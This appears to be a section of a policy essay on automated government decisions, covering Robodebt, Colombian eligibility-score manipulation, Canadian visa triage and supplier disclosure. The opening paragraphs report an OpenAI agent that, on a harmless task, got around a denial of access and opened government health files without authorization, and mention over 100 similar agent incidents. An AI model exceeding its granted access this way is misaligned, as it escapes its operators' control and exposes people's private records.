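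OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. The review followed an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare's systems, noticed the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI said the delay was due to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

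At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told the government about the breach much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review covered billions of runs, so such incidents may be rare per run, but the count includes only those that a company finds and chooses to disclose.

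After an OpenAI agent hacked a government portal, the Australian government set up a taskforce to review its own procedures and examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Officials privately thought it unlikely that OpenAI had. The government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

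Unlike the other cases in this section, this incident involved an agent that no government had given a job. The agent opened the files without authorization, and it made no decision about anyone's money or care. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent would award grants for a ministry. It is better evidence about permissions, because it shows that an agent with a harmless task may get around a denial of access when the system is poorly secured.

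People and agents can also have access without authority when nobody breaks in. The NEH sent its spreadsheet to DOGE's staff, but they had no legal power to cancel any grants. Similarly, Ruth's county might give its agent a login for the hospital's system so that it can read her record of falls. If the same login also opens her psychiatric notes, the agent can read those too, although the hospital agreed to share only the falls.

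## Judging whether an institution can answer for the decision

Ruth Dale's county can restrict what its agent's login can access, but it will still have to explain her award, pay for serious mistakes and change the rule if it turns out to be wrong. People who doubt that software will decide such cases without human direction often point to these duties. Some of their arguments are reasons to expect that institutions will keep people in charge, while others are reasons to oppose leaving people out, which can be good reasons even where agencies are quickly doing so.

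If applicants can rarely get a mistake corrected, that is a reason to oppose automation, but it isn't a reason to expect agencies to avoid it, because an agency that seldom loses an appeal has less to fear from automating.

### Keeping hold of the rule

The rule for awarding care largely determines how much the care will cost, so ministers and managers who answer for a budget have a strong reason to keep control of the rule. On this argument, automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who write the rules, and humans still direct the decisions.

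Robodebt illustrates this, because people had chosen its aim before any computer sent out a debt notice. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) draws on Jacob Priergaard's research into how the Australian government makes its budget. A cabinet committee requires departments to find savings. The part of government that delivered welfare payments couldn't change policies set by another department, so its two main ways to save money were cheaper service and stricter checks on claimants. Robodebt offered both, and officials estimated that it would save A$4 billion or more.

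But people can be responsible for a rule and still lose track of how the software applies it. Since 2018 an Australian system called the targeted compliance framework has automatically penalised unemployed people who don't meet the conditions for their benefit. In April 2022 parliament changed the law to make cancelling someone's payment discretionary, but the software went on cancelling payments as if the law still required it. Carney reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the department for taking 10 months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem.

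That software had no aim-level autonomy, because it hadn't chosen anything. It was applying a rule that parliament had repealed. A language-model agent could depart from its instructions more easily, since it has to interpret words like "urgently". The budget argument is a good reason to expect that institutions won't knowingly hand over their aims, but a weaker reason to expect that they would notice if the rule in the computer stopped matching the one they had chosen.

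### Who pays and who takes the blame

Software can produce a written reason for a decision, but it can't pay damages or resign. An organisation that lets software decide therefore stays liable for the decisions but has less control over them. That ought to make the organisation cautious, especially after cases like those against Air Canada and Uber.

Liability deters an organisation only if it expects to pay, and Robodebt shows how little a government could expect to pay. Carney uses the Royal Commission's count of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, which is higher than some other counts. The debts totalled A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 each. Only one in 2,000, or about 400, reached an external tribunal. If those debts had been of average size, and the government had cancelled them and refunded nobody else, the appeals would have cost it less than A$900,000.

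The actual cost was about A$2.4 billion, because a Federal Court test case established in 2019 that the method was unlawful, and a class action followed. An official planning the scheme in 2015 might well have expected a cost closer to the smaller figure. Taxpayers paid the larger one years after the scheme began, so even a very expensive failure may have had little effect on the people who designed it.

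Officials may also delegate decisions to avoid blame. A minister who has to cut spending may prefer a formula to a list of cuts, because the formula seems to have made the choice. Government lawyers unsuccessfully blamed ChatGPT in the case about cancelled humanities grants, but officials may still find that argument useful before a case gets to court.

Caseworkers face the same temptation. A caseworker who overrides the software has to justify herself if the case goes wrong, but if she accepts its output, she can say she followed the system. Green worries about the opposite, that the official who signs gets the blame, and both can happen, depending on the office.

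### Getting the data and buying the system

Agencies guard their records because the law restricts sharing, because they would take the blame for a leak, and sometimes because the records give them influence. This can slow down a large software system that combines records, or leave it with gaps. California, for example, refused to give its unredacted voter rolls to the federal government.

A determined government can overcome agencies' reluctance to share data. The new SAVE began searching Americans' Social Security records about two months after the president ordered it, and the Supreme Court has let it continue for now. That reluctance is therefore a poor reason to predict that large pools of data won't exist.

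Most public bodies buy their AI from companies, so they have to judge products they didn't build. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions about how a product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who supply or buy such systems.

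| What the FactSheet disclosed | Number, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| A clear account of what the product is for and its limits | 16 |
| Little or nothing about the training data | 22 |
| No performance results | 21 |

Of the 21 suppliers that gave no results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure for it. Others gave a figure that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. Suppose 95% of the applications to a benefit scheme are valid. A program that approves every application would be 95% accurate but would detect none of the invalid ones. A buyer needs to know which cases the supplier tested and which kinds of mistake the product made to interpret an accuracy figure.

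Suppliers had understandable reasons for saying little. They told Kuehnert and colleagues that public-records laws could expose their answers to competitors. Many build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. The coalition also publishes FactSheets in a searchable register, so some suppliers treated them as advertising. Buyers don't always press for more information, and one public employee said she cared only whether a product solved the problem.

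A supplier that leaves an answer blank may still have tested its product, and the buyer can investigate further. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, then relying on independent audits, pilots and the buyer's own tests. This seems right, because a county can learn a lot without seeing the training data. It could run 500 of its old cases through the product, have experienced caseworkers decide the same cases separately, and look at where the results differ.

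Carney would go further for welfare systems. If no supplier will sell a system whose workings the public can inspect, he wants the government to build its own, even at a higher price. A national benefits agency could probably do that, but few counties could.

### The pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions limit how fast AI changes society. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, and from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect adoption to take decades where mistakes are dangerous, however quickly the models improve.

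Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from the collection of predictive systems in "Against Predictive Optimization", which Kapoor helped to compile. Most of those systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods such as regression, with a fairly small number of facts that people had chosen. None used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because an institution can understand and test a simple model more easily.

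Canada's immigration department uses a predictive model, a decision tree, to sort applications for visitor visas. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that outside reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

An institution that is slow to adopt new methods can still be quick to let computers decide cases. Dutch tax computers settled most returns long before language models existed, and Robodebt's calculations required only division. A simple model can decide cases with as much autonomy as a complicated one, so the age of the technique is a poor guide to how often a person looks at the file.

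Germany, Finland and Britain have also passed laws that allow more automated decisions, and Australia's 2026 disability law lets computers take some administrative actions. According to the official explanation that Carney cites, the Australian law is meant to keep a role for a human official, and people will have to be notified when a computer acted.

Officials don't always wait for a law either, as DOGE's use of language models to screen contracts and grants showed.

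Some institutions have moved the other way. Michigan brought employees back into its fraud findings. In December 2025, the Australian department that had unlawfully cancelled benefits promised that public servants would always be involved in such penalties. Both changes came after the software had harmed people. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about complex systems in dangerous settings, but their argument gives much less reason to expect that people will keep deciding ordinary claims.

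### What an appeal can correct

The case against leaving people out of decisions would hold even if every agency left them out. Much of it concerns correcting errors. An appeal examines only one decision, so a tribunal can cancel one person's debt without changing the formula that produced it. If the formula is wrong for 100,000 people, either all of them have to appeal or someone has to change it.

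Tribunals did find the fault in Robodebt. Carney counts around 210 first-level rulings against it, out of the roughly 400 debts that reached a tribunal. This suggests about half of the people who got that far won because the method was wrong, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same cases. The government didn't appeal any of these rulings. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public ruling that applied to the whole scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that the government had wanted to avoid such a ruling.

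Few people reached a tribunal because the route was long. They first had to go through two internal reviews, which could take well over the department's target of 49 days. The department also delayed the formal decision that people needed before they could go to a tribunal.

Reforms in 2024 addressed some of this. A new Administrative Review Tribunal can publish anonymised versions of important rulings and send a significant case to a senior panel whose conclusions other members have to consider. If a fault affects many people, the tribunal's president can refer it to ministers, the department and an advisory council. The department then has three months to report what it has done.

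Carney tests these reforms by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. He concludes that individuals would be better protected but that the system would still react too slowly. Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously raised in a year. At that rate, a scheme would raise 260,000 more debts during the three months a department has to reply. The department would also only have to report what it did, which could be very little.

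The results so far are mixed. The first fault the new tribunal referred, in December 2024, was that computers had wrongly divided people's earnings between benefit fortnights, producing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. The department had already stopped recovering the affected debts. The advisory council declined to hold an inquiry, and parliament eventually dealt with the problem through a retrospective law and a compensation scheme. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful benefit cancellations.

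An appeal is even less useful against a step the applicant can't see. Canada's visa software sorts applications by complexity and can find that a straightforward applicant is eligible. An officer still checks every application for other problems, and officers make all refusals without seeing the software's rules or analysis. This is a careful design, since nobody gets an automated refusal and officers can't defer to a score they never see.

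The software can still affect how long people wait, and someone in a slow queue has no refusal to challenge. In its own assessment, the government says that the system has "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Das and colleagues found Reddit posts in which applicants said that long waits and refusals had disrupted jobs, weddings and a family's plans for help with a new baby. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts they collected were about visitor visas, and the posts can't show that the software caused anyone's delay. But they do show that an official assessment can overlook a kind of harm that applicants care about.

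Defenders of automation make a good point that one change to a program fixes every later case, whereas nobody can fix the separate bad habits of a thousand caseworkers all at once. The agency can also search for the people the old version affected, as Michigan did when it reviewed its software's fraud findings.

An agency can find all the cases a rule decided only if it has kept suitable records. Nobody had labelled the Robodebt cases, so staff had to read through tribunal files looking for people whose recorded earnings were suspiciously steady. Doing the same for internal reviews was too big a job to attempt. An agency that logs which version of a rule decided each case could list the affected cases in minutes.

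Someone also needs the power to order the change. The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for federal agencies, but Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be confident about enforcement.

### When people learn the formula

A fixed threshold gives everyone near it a reason to change the facts, and officials may have their own reasons to do so. In Colombia, a poverty score based on household interviews determined who could get help from social programmes, including health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, used the distribution of the scores to look for cheating.

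If nobody is manipulating the scores, about as many households should fall just above the threshold as just below it. If we expect 1,000 on each side but find 1,300 on the eligible side and 700 on the other, somebody has probably moved about 300 households across the threshold.

Camacho and Conover found a sharp break of this kind at Colombia's threshold. It appeared suddenly when local officials received the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The number of interviews had already been rising around local elections before officials had the formula. Camacho and Conover also report direct manipulation that lowered some households' scores. Real changes in poverty wouldn't produce such a sharp break at the threshold, and the link with competitive elections suggests that politicians seeking votes contributed to it, in addition to any households that lied for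 their own benefit.

Colombia later changed the formula to include a prediction of how much a household could earn, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. The government also began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases. These checks make lying harder, but they require far more personal data, and each database adds a chance of attaching the wrong record to someone. Karisma describes the new formula as an attempt to reduce the number of poor people who could get benefits, so preventing fraud may not have been the only aim.

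Keeping the formula secret takes less effort, but it doesn't stop people from adapting. Canadian visa applicants don't know how officers judge their finances, so they trade guesses on Reddit about how large a bank balance to show. One person asked whether C$1,500 had really been too little for a friend with a four-hour stopover. Das and colleagues warn that this guesswork may encourage people to misrepresent their circumstances, which would lead to more checks and longer waits for later applicants.

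Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Even the experienced lawyers who challenged Robodebt in court didn't know exactly how it worked. Another Australian formula, which sorts unemployed people into levels of job support, is still secret. The government publishes no figures on how often it is wrong. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula.

The risk to an agency of publishing a formula depends mainly on who supplies the facts. Applicants can't change their age and can't easily change the wages an employer reports, but interview answers are easier to alter. In Colombia, problems arose when officials who had influence over the scores also learned how to calculate them. Giving those two jobs to different people would have reduced the risk without hiding the formula from the public.

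Fraud checks are harder, because dishonest claimants can learn from a list of suspicious patterns what to avoid. Carney wants the code of every welfare system to be available on request, with no exceptions, though he wouldn't let people appeal just because a program selected them for investigation. For fraud checks, giving an independent auditor full access to the formula seems better than publishing it. Carney's case for publication is strong for benefits and care awards, where people need to know the reasons for what they received.

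### Compared with human officials

Most of these complaints also apply to people. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) compared US asylum decisions and found that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A judge can also give plausible written reasons for every refusal without anyone discovering that another judge in the same court would have granted the claim.

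Fixed code gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. An auditor could also run 10,000 invented applications through it overnight, changing only the applicant's nationality to see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a judge. These advantages, together with Recht's evidence that statistical rules usually do at least as well as experts who have the same data, make a serious case for software.

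Consistency is less valuable when the rule may be wrong. Suppose 100 officials apply a new law, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. On average, ten will misread it, affecting about a tenth of applicants. If one of those officials instead writes a program that decides every case, there is a 10% chance that a misreading affects every applicant. The average number of mistakes is the same. But when officials disagree, similar applicants get different results, and a lawyer or supervisor who compares the files has a clue that something is wrong. A program based on a misreading applies it to everyone, so comparing its decisions won't reveal the mistake.

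Outsiders can test a program only if the agency lets them. The Australian government has rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so a government could still hide crucial details of a future scheme in them. Language models are also less predictable than fixed code.

Slow officials harm people who are waiting for care or money, but slowness also limits the damage from a bad rule. Staff used to raise 20,000 debts a year, and at that rate Robodebt's 794,000 false debts would have taken nearly 40 years to raise.

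The case for letting software decide is therefore stronger when the rule is settled, the facts are reliable, outsiders can test the program and the agency can undo its mistakes. An ordinary tax return meets most of these conditions, but Ruth's application doesn't, because the county's form left out the information she most needed to give.

An agency can also get some of the benefit of consistency while officials still make the decisions. It could run a program on each file after the official has decided, and send the cases where the program and the official disagree most to a second official who hasn't seen either answer. In Miami, that might have drawn attention to both judges. The reviews would take some staff time, and some of the disagreements would come from the program's mistakes.
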